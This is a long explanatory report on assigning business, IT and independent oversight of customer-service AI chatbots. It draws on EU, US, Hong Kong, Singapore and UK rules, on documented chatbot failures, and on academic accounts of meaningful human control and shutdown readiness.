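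Article 26 governs how deployers use high-risk systems. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. It must also tell customers when the system is helping to make decisions about them.

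The company must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a chatbot could cause one by refusing people credit because of their ethnic origin, even if no one at the company notices a technical fault.

Under Article 27, companies that use AI to assess credit must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work and what the company will do if something goes wrong, including its internal governance and complaint handling. This comes closer than anything else in the Act to requiring a written division of duties, but the company decides how to divide them.

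### Whether the business and IT split would comply

The Act places these duties on the organisation. According to the European Commission, employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers, so neither the head of customer service nor the head of IT is one. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for oversight. A company could assign oversight to its business side, IT or a separate risk team, and a regulator would ask whether the people chosen can do it.

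The business owner has a good claim to "authority" because this manager can order the chatbot restricted or stopped. The Act does not define the term for individual overseers, but the Commission interprets a deployer's authority as responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, without insisting on technical control. By analogy, a manager without technical access to the chatbot could still have authority. Under Article 14, however, overseers should also be able to interrupt the system, so the manager's order would fall short if nobody could carry it out until after the weekend. The on-call engineer can interrupt the chatbot but lacks the authority to decide to, and so needs a written right to act.

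The "competence" requirement is harder for the business owner to meet. A head of customer service knows the returns rules but may know nothing about lending. Once the chatbot assesses credit, whoever runs the company's credit decisions is the better business owner for that function. An engineer can recognise some faults without lending expertise. If the chatbot normally refuses 30% of applicants, the chance that it would refuse a given ten in a row is about six in a million, so an engineer who sees ten straight refusals can tell that something has broken. But if an update made the chatbot treat parental leave as unemployment, and refusals rose from 30% to 32%, the engineer would see nothing odd. A credit specialist reading the refusals could recognise the error and the possible discrimination.

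Splitting oversight between people can comply if each person has both competence and authority for their own part of the job. It probably fails if one person has all the competence and another has all the authority, for example if a credit specialist reads the refusals but can only email a manager about them. She should be able to reverse a refusal herself, and to suspend credit decisions if she finds several with the same fault. She also needs "support", because a specialist who has an hour to check 400 refusals can't oversee much, even with competence and authority.

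The company also has to cover the hours when none of these people are working. It could let the chatbot collect applications overnight and leave the decisions until morning, which is much cheaper than a night shift of credit specialists.

### When the chatbot itself decides: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied to automated credit decisions since May 2018, so companies already have a rule to follow before the AI Act's rules on them take effect in December 2027. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies to any kind of software, whether or not the use is listed in Annex III.

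Automatically refusing an online credit application is the GDPR's example of an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Cancelling a customer's phone contract would also count, because it ends a legal relationship. Refusing a refund for a €30 kettle probably would not, although refusing a refund worth a month's income might be significant enough. Telling a customer that a parcel will arrive on Thursday does not count.

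A company may still automate these decisions if doing so is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can demand that a person intervene, can give their side and can contest the result. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a company planning to rely on the contract exception should check the text in force.

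A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an employee clicks "approve". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant credit. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's recommendation that staff nearly always follow. The EU's data protection authorities advise that the person who reviews a decision needs the authority and competence to change it. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires overseers to have authority and competence.

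An overseer under the AI Act monitors the whole system and might stop it for everyone, whereas a customer who contests a refusal under the GDPR needs someone to review one application. A lender that switches off its chatbot after a fault may need some staff to take new applications while others reconsider the refusals already issued.

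## How bank supervisors assign responsibility for customer-facing AI

The EU AI Act requires a company to put capable people in charge of a high-risk system but lets the company choose them. Bank supervisors, the public agencies that inspect and can penalise banks, have long been more specific about who does what. In 2011 American supervisors told banks to separate the people who check a model from those who build and use it. Since 2016 British banks have had to tell their supervisors which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and the supervisors can fine that manager personally.

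These rules are older than generative chatbots, so supervisors have had to decide how far to extend them. In April 2026, the American agencies left generative AI out of their new model guidance, while supervisors in Hong Kong and Singapore have issued guidance that covers it.

### Owners, developers and validators

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. A model here means a calculation that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had trusted models that badly underestimated their risks, and too few independent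 people had challenged the results.

Under SR 11-7, if a bank used a model to decide on car loans, the lending department owned the model and bore the risk of using it. The department had to report changes and make sure the model had passed its checks. The developers built, tested and documented the model. Validators, who had neither built nor used it and had no stake in the outcome, examined its assumptions and compared its estimates with what borrowers later did.

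The bank was supposed to review each model at least once a year. Staff who controlled model risk needed the authority to restrict a model's use, not just report problems. The board and senior management remained responsible for the whole process, and internal auditors checked that it worked.

If a bank had applied these roles to a chatbot, the head of customer service would have been the owner, and IT and the supplier the developers. The usual pair of business owner and IT owner includes no validator. Either owner can test the chatbot, but neither can do so independently because both helped to launch it.

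### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of independent checking but gives banks more freedom in how they do it.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
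| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model's risk and changes warrant |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Objective experts; rigour matters more than where they sit in the organisation |
| Use before validation | Allowed with extra caution | Allowed if urgent, with limits or closer monitoring |

SR 26-2 also states that examiners will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model causes the bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

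The agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance can cover only part of a single chat. If a customer asks a chatbot why the bank refused her a loan, the guidance covers the conventional model that scored her application but not the language model that words the explanation. A validator could therefore approve the score without anyone checking whether the chatbot gave her the right reason.

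### What still applies to an American bank's chatbot

Under a footnote in SR 26-2, banks should use their existing risk management to choose controls for systems the guidance doesn't cover. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made the same point about generative AI in May. The bank therefore has to decide for itself who checks the chatbot, and be able to defend that choice to an examiner.

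Consumer law applies whatever software the bank uses. If a chatbot tells customers that an overdraft costs $10 when it costs $35, the bank may have committed a deceptive practice. The federal banking agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers also still applies for now. It covers a supplier relationship from planning to termination and lists 17 matters to consider in the contract, including the right to audit, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*. The agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026 but extended the comment period in November.

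In April, the OCC also announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would issue a joint request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned on 12 June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not seem to have published it by the end of November. The FDIC has published its own request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it concerns IT examinations in general.

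On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that tells its examiners what to look for and is named after the federal government's new term for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator and notes that it mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. The OCC (2026) lists customer service among the uses it covers and asks who monitors each system and who is accountable for its use. The framework imposes no new requirements and lets each bank choose who is accountable.

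The framework calls for stronger controls where a failure could do more harm. In one example, a simple program that can start payments ranks as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that messages an AI agent sends to customers on its own initiative fall in the second-highest of four risk tiers. It also reports that the OCC specifically warns about invented fees, rates, account details and policies.

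After a chatbot error, a bank may need to find every affected customer, work out what each one lost, and get independent confirmation that it has finished. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong overdraft fee to 40 customers a day for three days. As many as 120 customers may have relied on the answer, so at $25 each the bank would owe at most $3,000. The bank can easily pay that, but finding the customers is harder, because a search of the logs for "overdraft" will miss those who asked about "going below zero". The business owner also has an incentive to stop searching early, so an independent check of the customer list is more useful here than a check of the arithmetic.

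The OCC has no specific rule requiring banks to be able to shut down their chatbots, but a bank that cannot explain how it would do so will have a difficult examination. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches among the framework's themes, and The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds procedures for suspending a system and reversing harmful actions. CNA reported that examiners were already asking about kill switches in June. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October, federal supervisors were asking how banks could shut down autonomous systems.

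Smaller banks will face similar questions from state examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Hong Kong: the board answers, and people check early replies

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor and de facto central bank, addressed customer chatbots directly in *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a circular it sent to banks on 19 August 2024. The board and senior management "remain accountable for all the GenAI-driven decisions and processes", even when they delegate the work, and must consider the effects on customers through a suitable committee. The circular does not require a bank to name one person for each chatbot.

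Early in a chatbot's use, banks should keep a "human-in-the-loop" to make sure its output is accurate and not misleading. Read strictly, this means an employee checks each reply before the customer sees it. With 200 chats an hour, four replies per chat and one minute per check, a bank would need 14 people just to check replies. Starting with a tenth of the customers would reduce that to two.

The HKMA does not define when the early stage ends, so the business owner needs a rule. One option is to continue the early stage until checkers have read 3,000 replies in a row without finding a serious error. If errors occur independently, the bank could then be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about one in 1,000. At 80 replies an hour, this would take at least 38 hours of chats. The chatbot could still fail on subjects that customers rarely asked about, so the bank should also test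 rare and risky questions.

Customers should be able to opt out of generative AI during the early stage, as far as practicable, or at least ask for a review of its decisions. The bank must also tell them the AI's purpose and limits. A bank that offers an opt-out needs trained staff to serve the customers who use it, and those staff could be part of the fallback if the chatbot stops.

The circular requires validation but sets no timetable for later reviews and does not mention a shutdown arrangement. It refers banks to the HKMA's 2019 principles on managing AI risk, so a bank shouldn't take the omission as permission to launch without a shutdown arrangement. Shen described the guidelines as non-binding in the South China Morning Post, but it would be risky for a bank to ignore its supervisor's written expectations.

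### Singapore: final guidelines, in two stages

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued the final version of its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover every kind of AI at every financial institution, while Singapore's framework for AI agents covers all sectors.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | MAS publishes a draft for comment |
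| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues the final guidelines |
| 7 October 2027 | Institutions should have oversight, an inventory of AI uses and risk assessments in place |
| 7 October 2028 | Institutions should also have controls over testing, human oversight, monitoring and suppliers in place |

The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* and Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* ("MAS issues AI risk guidelines: institutions bear main responsibility for third-party AI") describe the two stages. In the year between them, a bank will be expected to list its chatbot and rate the chatbot's risks, but the expectations on testing will not yet apply. The bank can test earlier, and one that launches a chatbot in 2027 would be unwise to wait.

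Like the HKMA, MAS makes the board and senior management responsible for oversight, but it also expects institutions to name accountable people at a lower level. The inventory should include the people accountable for each system and its approved uses, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Those people could be the business owner, the IT owner or both. Managers can delegate tasks to staff or suppliers, but the institution remains accountable for what a supplier's chatbot tells customers.

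The board and senior management must regularly review the policies and risks, and the institution must review its controls. Simple policies are enough for low-risk work such as proofreading emails. A chatbot that explains loan terms would probably need more, because a wrong answer could cost a customer money.

MAS says that a bank should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a supplier's AI service if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It also wants institutions to consider contingency plans before they choose a supplier. This guidance comes close to requiring a shutdown arrangement, but a bank could have a plan to replace a supplier over several months and still be unable to turn off its chatbot immediately outside business hours.

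### The United Kingdom: a senior manager the supervisor can fine

The UK's Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, ties responsibility to individuals more firmly than the other systems do. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees banks' financial soundness, approve people for the most senior posts. The bank must give the supervisors a written statement of each person's responsibilities.

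The regime has no separate post for AI. The senior manager in charge of retail banking would normally answer for what a chatbot tells customers about overdrafts, and the holder of the chief operations function would answer for its technology. This resembles the split between business and IT owners, but usually at a higher level than the people who run the chatbot. For example, a head of customer service may own the chatbot inside the bank, while the supervisor holds that person's boss accountable.

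Senior managers can delegate the work, but they must choose a suitable person and oversee them effectively. To penalise a manager for a bank's breach, a supervisor has to show that the manager was responsible for that activity at the time and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. If the chatbot gave a wrong answer, a manager would have a good defence if they had approved a sensible testing plan and read the results, but not if they had named a deputy and never asked for a report.

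The PRA has used its powers against an IT executive. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly, including checking whether the supplier was ready. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million. The case did not involve AI, but an IT owner who accepts a supplier's assurance that a new model behaves like the old one takes a similar risk.

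The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, also requires firms to monitor whether customers get good outcomes, and their boards must assess the results at least once a year. The PRA's principles for model risk apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must make a senior manager responsible for how they manage model risk and have models independently validated. The PRA's definition of a model includes those whose output is not a number, so the principles could cover a generative chatbot, which SR 26-2 excludes.

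None of these British rules specifically requires a shutdown procedure for a chatbot. Rules on algorithmic trading do require firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, because a faulty program can lose large sums in minutes. A chatbot that gives customers the wrong overdraft fee does harm more slowly, but a senior manager who learned of the error on Friday and had no way to stop the chatbot until Monday would struggle to show that she had taken reasonable steps.

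It is less clear how much a senior manager must understand about the AI itself. In 2025 the FCA said it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer rules apply to AI and what assurance it expects from senior managers. Without that guidance, a manager has to judge what counts as reasonable steps for a system whose answers nobody can fully predict.

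| | Who must be named | Can they delegate? | What the bank must review | Shutdown arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody specific; the bank decides | Yes, but the bank stays responsible | Whatever its own risk management and the law require | Not required, though examiners ask |
| Hong Kong | The board and senior management as a group | The work, but not the accountability | The model, with human checks early on | Not in the 2024 circular |
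| Singapore | The board and senior management, plus accountable people for each AI system | The work, but not the accountability | AI policies, risks and controls, regularly | Suspension if a supplier's risk is too high |
| United Kingdom | An approved senior manager for each area | Yes, with effective supervision | Customer outcomes, at least once a year | No specific rule for chatbots |

### What an independent checker adds

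Someone who gains nothing from the chatbot's savings or availability has less reason to overlook a fault. A separate reviewer may also find errors that the business owner's staff miss. If two reviewers each recognise seven wrong answers in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss a particular error is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, compared with 30% for one reviewer alone.

The gain from a second review disappears if both reviewers make the same mistakes. If they compare the chatbot's answers with the same outdated list of fees, the second reviewer will miss the same errors as the first. The second reviewer should therefore write separate test questions and take the answers from the contract that customers sign, even though this takes longer than reusing the business owner's list.

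The checker also needs the power to get problems fixed. SR 26-2 calls criticism "effective challenge" when it comes from people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The auditors of New York's MyCity chatbot had the expertise and independence but not the standing, because the office that ran it could reject their recommendations. Commonwealth Bank's staff got the job cuts reversed only after their union went to a tribunal.

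A bank could give its checker a narrower power than shutting the chatbot down. For example, she could keep the chatbot from answering questions on a new subject until it passes her tests, or require staff to check its answers about fees. The business owner could appeal the checker's decision to the chief risk officer but could not overrule it alone. The on-call engineer should still be able to stop the chatbot in an emergency without waiting for the checker.

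### Slower changes and shared blame

Independent validation can delay work. The opinion article in American Banker argues that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to language models had slowed thoughtful deployment. It says the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but criticizes them for not replacing it.

Slow validation is a particular problem for chatbots because they change so often. If a full validation takes three weeks and the bank edits the system prompt every week, the validator will always be reporting on a version that customers no longer use. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, criticise rules that assume a model stays stable between reviews for this reason, though they are mainly concerned with trading systems that keep retraining. A chatbot's language model usually doesn't learn from its chats, but new prompts, documents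 and model versions cause the same difficulty. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC also recognises this difficulty.

After each edit, the checker could have software run her own test questions, keeping the answers from the people who edit the prompt. Full validation would then be necessary only when the chatbot gets a new model, a new subject or permission to do something new, such as waive a fee. If the chatbot is already giving customers the wrong fee, the business owner should correct it at once and have the checker review the correction the next day.

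ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, asked the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) to rely on its existing technology risk rules instead of creating "parallel, duplicative processes". MAS seems to have accepted at least part of this request, because its final guidelines let institutions use their existing governance structures and do not require a separate AI committee. A bank that already has validators for its credit models can ask them to examine the chatbot, though they will need help from someone who knows how customers phrase their questions.

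Dividing responsibility between a business owner and a validator can blur accountability, as joint ownership can. The owner may stop reading chats because the validator approved the system, while the validator assumes the owner would have noticed any errors since then. American Banker similarly complains that AI committees can make a bank appear to be dealing with a risk. It asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

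The best protection is probably to limit what the checker signs. Instead of "approved", her report could state that she tested 200 questions about fees and cards on 3 May, that the chatbot got four wrong, and that she did not test mortgages. The business owner would then sign the decision to launch, including whether to accept the four errors or leave mortgages out. If the chatbot later misquotes a mortgage rate, it will be clear that the owner released it on a subject nobody had tested.

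No one knows how many financial firms have arrangements of this kind. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they surveyed had no working governance framework for AI agents, but the respondents volunteered through a LinkedIn poll. Their count of official filings is more reliable. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, 24 reported a formal policy. These are investment firms, not banks, and a firm can have a policy without anyone checking whether staff follow it.

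A shop with no supervisor and no validation department can still arrange an independent review with little effort. The Federal Reserve considers the rigour of a review more important than the reviewer's place in the organisation. Someone from the finance team, whose budget does not depend on the chatbot, could spend a day each quarter asking it about refunds and comparing its answers with the shop's published terms. The reviewer should send the results to both the managing director and the head of customer service, because otherwise the head of customer service might be the only person to see them.

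## What the cases show about human control

A company can name a business owner, an IT owner and an independent checker for its chatbot and still have little control over it. NEDA had people in charge of Tessa throughout 2022, but, according to its chief executive, nobody had told them that the chatbot could now write its own answers. Researchers in philosophy, law and psychology have tried to define what people need, besides a title, to control an automated system.

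### Two accounts of human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from weapons that choose their own targets, but they mean their account to apply more widely. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. One example of failure is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photos but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To find such a fault, a tester has to change the facts and see whether the output changes. A shop could change the returns period from 30 days to 14 in a test copy of its knowledge base. If the chatbot still answers "30 days", its earlier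 correct answers did not depend on the shop's rule.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail with weapons. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide how to use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

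Dividing responsibility for a chatbot between business and IT can produce the same gap. The IT owner may know that the chatbot sometimes invents rules but consider its answers customer service's responsibility. The head of customer service may accept responsibility for the answers but believe that the chatbot only repeats the knowledge base. Both could carry out all their assigned duties, and still no one at the company would meet the tracing condition. To close the gap, the business owner needs to know how chatbots go wrong, though not how to run a server. An hour spent reviewing twenty bad transcripts with the IT owner would be a good start.

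In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) want at least one person to have not only an informed understanding but also decisive control. They propose writing requirements for human oversight when specifying the software, as developers already do for security and privacy. Most participants in their user study were students, and the researchers have not tried the method in industrial projects. Still, a shop could easily add a sentence to its specification requiring that the head of customer service can get any topic blocked within 15 minutes, at any hour.

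Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer conditions that are easier to check one by one. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see when to act and what to do
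- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can undermine
- fitting intentions, a wish to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests proper weight.

They allow for degrees of each, so a chatbot that explains delivery times needs less oversight than one that assesses credit. They also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A business owner's right to order a shutdown is also a pseudo-option on nights when nobody would carry out the order.

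On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the risk. Such a person can still be a bad overseer, for example by leaving a faulty chatbot running because its mistakes save money.

### Which condition failed in each case

The table applies these conditions to the chatbots described earlier, with "knowledge" standing for epistemic access.

| Chatbot | Condition that failed | On whose side | What went wrong |
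|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Knowledge | The airline; the record doesn't show which team | No evidence that anyone compared the chatbot's answer with the fares page |
| MyCity, before the press tests | Knowledge | The technology office, with no business owner checking the rules | Journalists exposed errors on basic rules |
| MyCity, after the press tests | Intentions, arguably | City Hall | The mayor knew of the errors and kept the chatbot online |
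| Tessa | Knowledge | The charity, as business owner | A supplier's upgrade added generated answers that NEDA says it never approved |
| DPD | Knowledge | Unclear; possibly both business and IT | A customer found the fault after a system update |
| Drift | Knowledge | The supplier, then its customers' security staff | An intruder copied data for days before anyone cancelled the stolen tokens |
| Commonwealth Bank | Causal power, as a risk | Business side | Planned job cuts would have left few people to cover for the voice bot |

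In five of the seven cases, the organization did not know about the fault soon enough. NEDA and DPD both withdrew the faulty service within days of the public complaint, so a clearer right to stop it would have helped them little, and they needed to find the fault sooner. MyCity is the exception, because the city knew about the errors for 22 months and had full power to act on them.

These cases probably exaggerate how often knowledge is the weak point. Most became public because an outsider noticed the fault first. When a company's own reviewer finds a wrong answer and gets the topic blocked within a few hours, it does not make the news.

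The judgement about City Hall's intentions is open to dispute. Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to weigh risks against other interests, and Mayor Adams saw live use as the way to find the chatbot's faults. However, he could have continued the experiment without the riskiest subjects. Sterz and colleagues also describe how a second role can distort an overseer's intentions, as when a hiring manager has to check software for unfairness while under pressure to interview only the strongest candidates. A mayor who has publicly praised a chatbot has a similar conflict, as does a head of customer service with a savings target.

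No case in the table shows a failure of self-control, but the published accounts rarely describe individual reviewers and engineers, so we cannot tell from them whether someone was too tired or bored to notice a fault. Klarna is not in the table because no published account describes a fault it needed to stop.

### Many hands

If several people each contribute a little to a wrong answer, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson (1980) examined this difficulty, now known as the problem of many hands, in governments. He argued that two usual responses, blaming the person at the top and blaming everyone together, distort the idea of responsibility. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), he explains that if only the organisation is responsible, all its members are equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each did.

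Holding only the company responsible works well enough for a customer who wants compensation. Moffatt didn't need to know which employee had neglected the chatbot. But it works badly inside the company, because nobody learns which job to change. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) criticises the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for writing that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. DPD's explanation that "an error occurred after a system update" also names no one. That may be acceptable in a statement to the press, but an internal report should record who released the update and who should have tested it.

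Thompson first advises describing the failure narrowly, for example as "nobody ran the returns questions after Friday's update," which narrows responsibility to one or two people. A failure described only as "the chatbot misled customers" has too many causes for anyone to answer for it.

He then examines the excuses those people are likely to give. Ignorance excuses an executive only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. She has no excuse if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if she didn't foresee the exact one. A head of customer service can't predict that an update will remove the exception for damaged goods, but she should expect updates to break some answers.

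The excuse "If I hadn't approved it, someone else would have" also fails, because every possible approver could use it and nobody would be responsible. People who say "I had no choice" usually mean that their choices were unattractive. For example, a business owner who has to accept a supplier's new model can still limit the subjects it answers questions about.

Thompson also notes that the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, though they usually should have. The same split arises on a Saturday night when the engineer has the password but the manager who would recognise the error is absent. Thompson recommends naming overseers in advance to be accountable for the arrangement itself. They should be independent and knowledgeable, though he admits that these can conflict, because people often learn how an organisation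 really works from friends inside it.

This advice conflicts with the usual way of appointing a business owner. Thompson thinks it isn't enough to add oversight to an existing manager's job description, which is what a company does when it gives the chatbot to its head of customer service. But his examples are a terrorist attack, a huge oil spill and a financial crisis, and a shop with one chatbot can reasonably settle for less. The quarterly check by someone from the finance team would, at little cost, provide some of the independence he wants.

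### Whether the business owner is a "moral crumple zone"

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complicated automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have stayed on, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading elsewhere. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to explanations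 that cite only those mistakes.

A business owner without technical access may have to explain an error that came from a supplier's update, in software she can neither inspect nor change. In that respect she resembles the people Elish describes, who are closest to the controls, but she usually has more influence than they do. She approves the launch, sets the number of staff on duty and accepts the risk of wrong answers. Her role is therefore closer to that of the managers at Three Mile Island than to that of the operators.

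She does become a crumple zone if the company gives her the title without those powers. Suppose the directors chose the chatbot and the launch date before appointing her, nobody tells her about updates, and IT puts her requests in the same queue as printer repairs. Her name on the form would then protect the directors and the supplier, but not customers.

The on-call engineer fits the description better. According to Elish, the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. An engineer who receives a screenshot from an angry customer at night, with no list of correct answers and no permission to block a topic, is in much the same position. Even permission may not be enough, because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, people who must justify each intervention may avoid intervening when they expect to struggle to explain it. An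 engineer who has to write a report after every shutdown, but never after leaving the chatbot on, has a reason to leave it on.

In the public cases, press and customers mostly blamed Air Canada, DPD and New York City as organisations, and there is little sign of individual managers taking the blame. Elish's own counterexample may help explain this. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer was blamed. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software. With a chatbot, employees don't need an investigation to protect them, because the embarrassing screenshot shows the company's name and nobody who works there. Blame may be distributed quite differently inside the company, but it seldom leaves a public record.

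Elish also writes about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability. A business owner could lose her job over a chatbot even if it would never expose her to a lawsuit.

Customers may be more at risk than managers of becoming the crumple zone. Elish suggests that this happened to drivers who rear-ended Google's self-driving test cars. They took the blame, although the cars may have helped cause the collisions by driving in unexpected ways. A website that offers trusted answers and then tells users to double-check all of them puts its customers in a similar position. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI moved part of its share of the blame to the user or the victim. The tribunal in Moffatt's case refused to shift the blame to the customer, but most customers never reach a tribunal.

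### Controlling what one cannot operate

One objection to the concern about technical access is that executives routinely control things they cannot operate. An airline's chief executive can ground a fleet without knowing how to fly, and a hospital director can close an operating theatre without being a surgeon.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control without being nearby or giving the final command. They discuss a proposal that commanders could control autonomous weapons by following a proper targeting procedure before launch. They accept that such rules help, but object that a procedure doesn't guarantee that a commander understands the weapon.

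The executives are therefore right that a business owner doesn't need the administrator's password, but their reply doesn't show that a title is enough. The airline's chief executive can ground the fleet because engineers tell her about defects and a practised routine gets her order to every airport. A head of customer service needs similar reports and a similar routine for the chatbot, which many companies have not set up.

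Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of pilots suggests how a business owner can find out whether she has control of a chatbot. Many aircraft have a system that can take over to avoid a collision. Before the flight, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and is later locked out, he is still responsible, because he could have discovered the problem earlier. Similarly, the business owner could order a trial shutdown of the chatbot before launch, without warning and on a Sunday evening. If nobody carries out the order and she launches anyway, she can't later use her lack of access as an excuse.

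The comparison with executives also has a weakness, because executives mostly control people. If the head of customer service tells her staff never to refund opened goods, someone will probably ask about goods that customers find broken when they open the box. If she puts the same sentence in the system prompt, no one asks, and the chatbot may refuse the customers with broken goods or ignore the instruction in some conversations. She can order an engineer to block a topic as she would direct any other employee, but when she tries to control the chatbot by rewording its instructions, she has to test the result every time.

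### How many organisations can stop their AI

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 professionals in those fields worldwide. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer.

A later ISACA newsletter (2026) reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 20% believed they could halt a system within an hour without knowing of any such process. Some of them may be right, but they are relying on a procedure that is undocumented or not regularly tested.

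These figures are weaker evidence about customer-service chatbots than they seem. They cover every kind of AI system, including internal tools. A respondent who doesn't know how long a shutdown would take may still work for an organization that can carry one out, and a colleague in operations may know the answer. ISACA also has an interest in a worrying result, because it sells courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, which it promotes in the same announcement.

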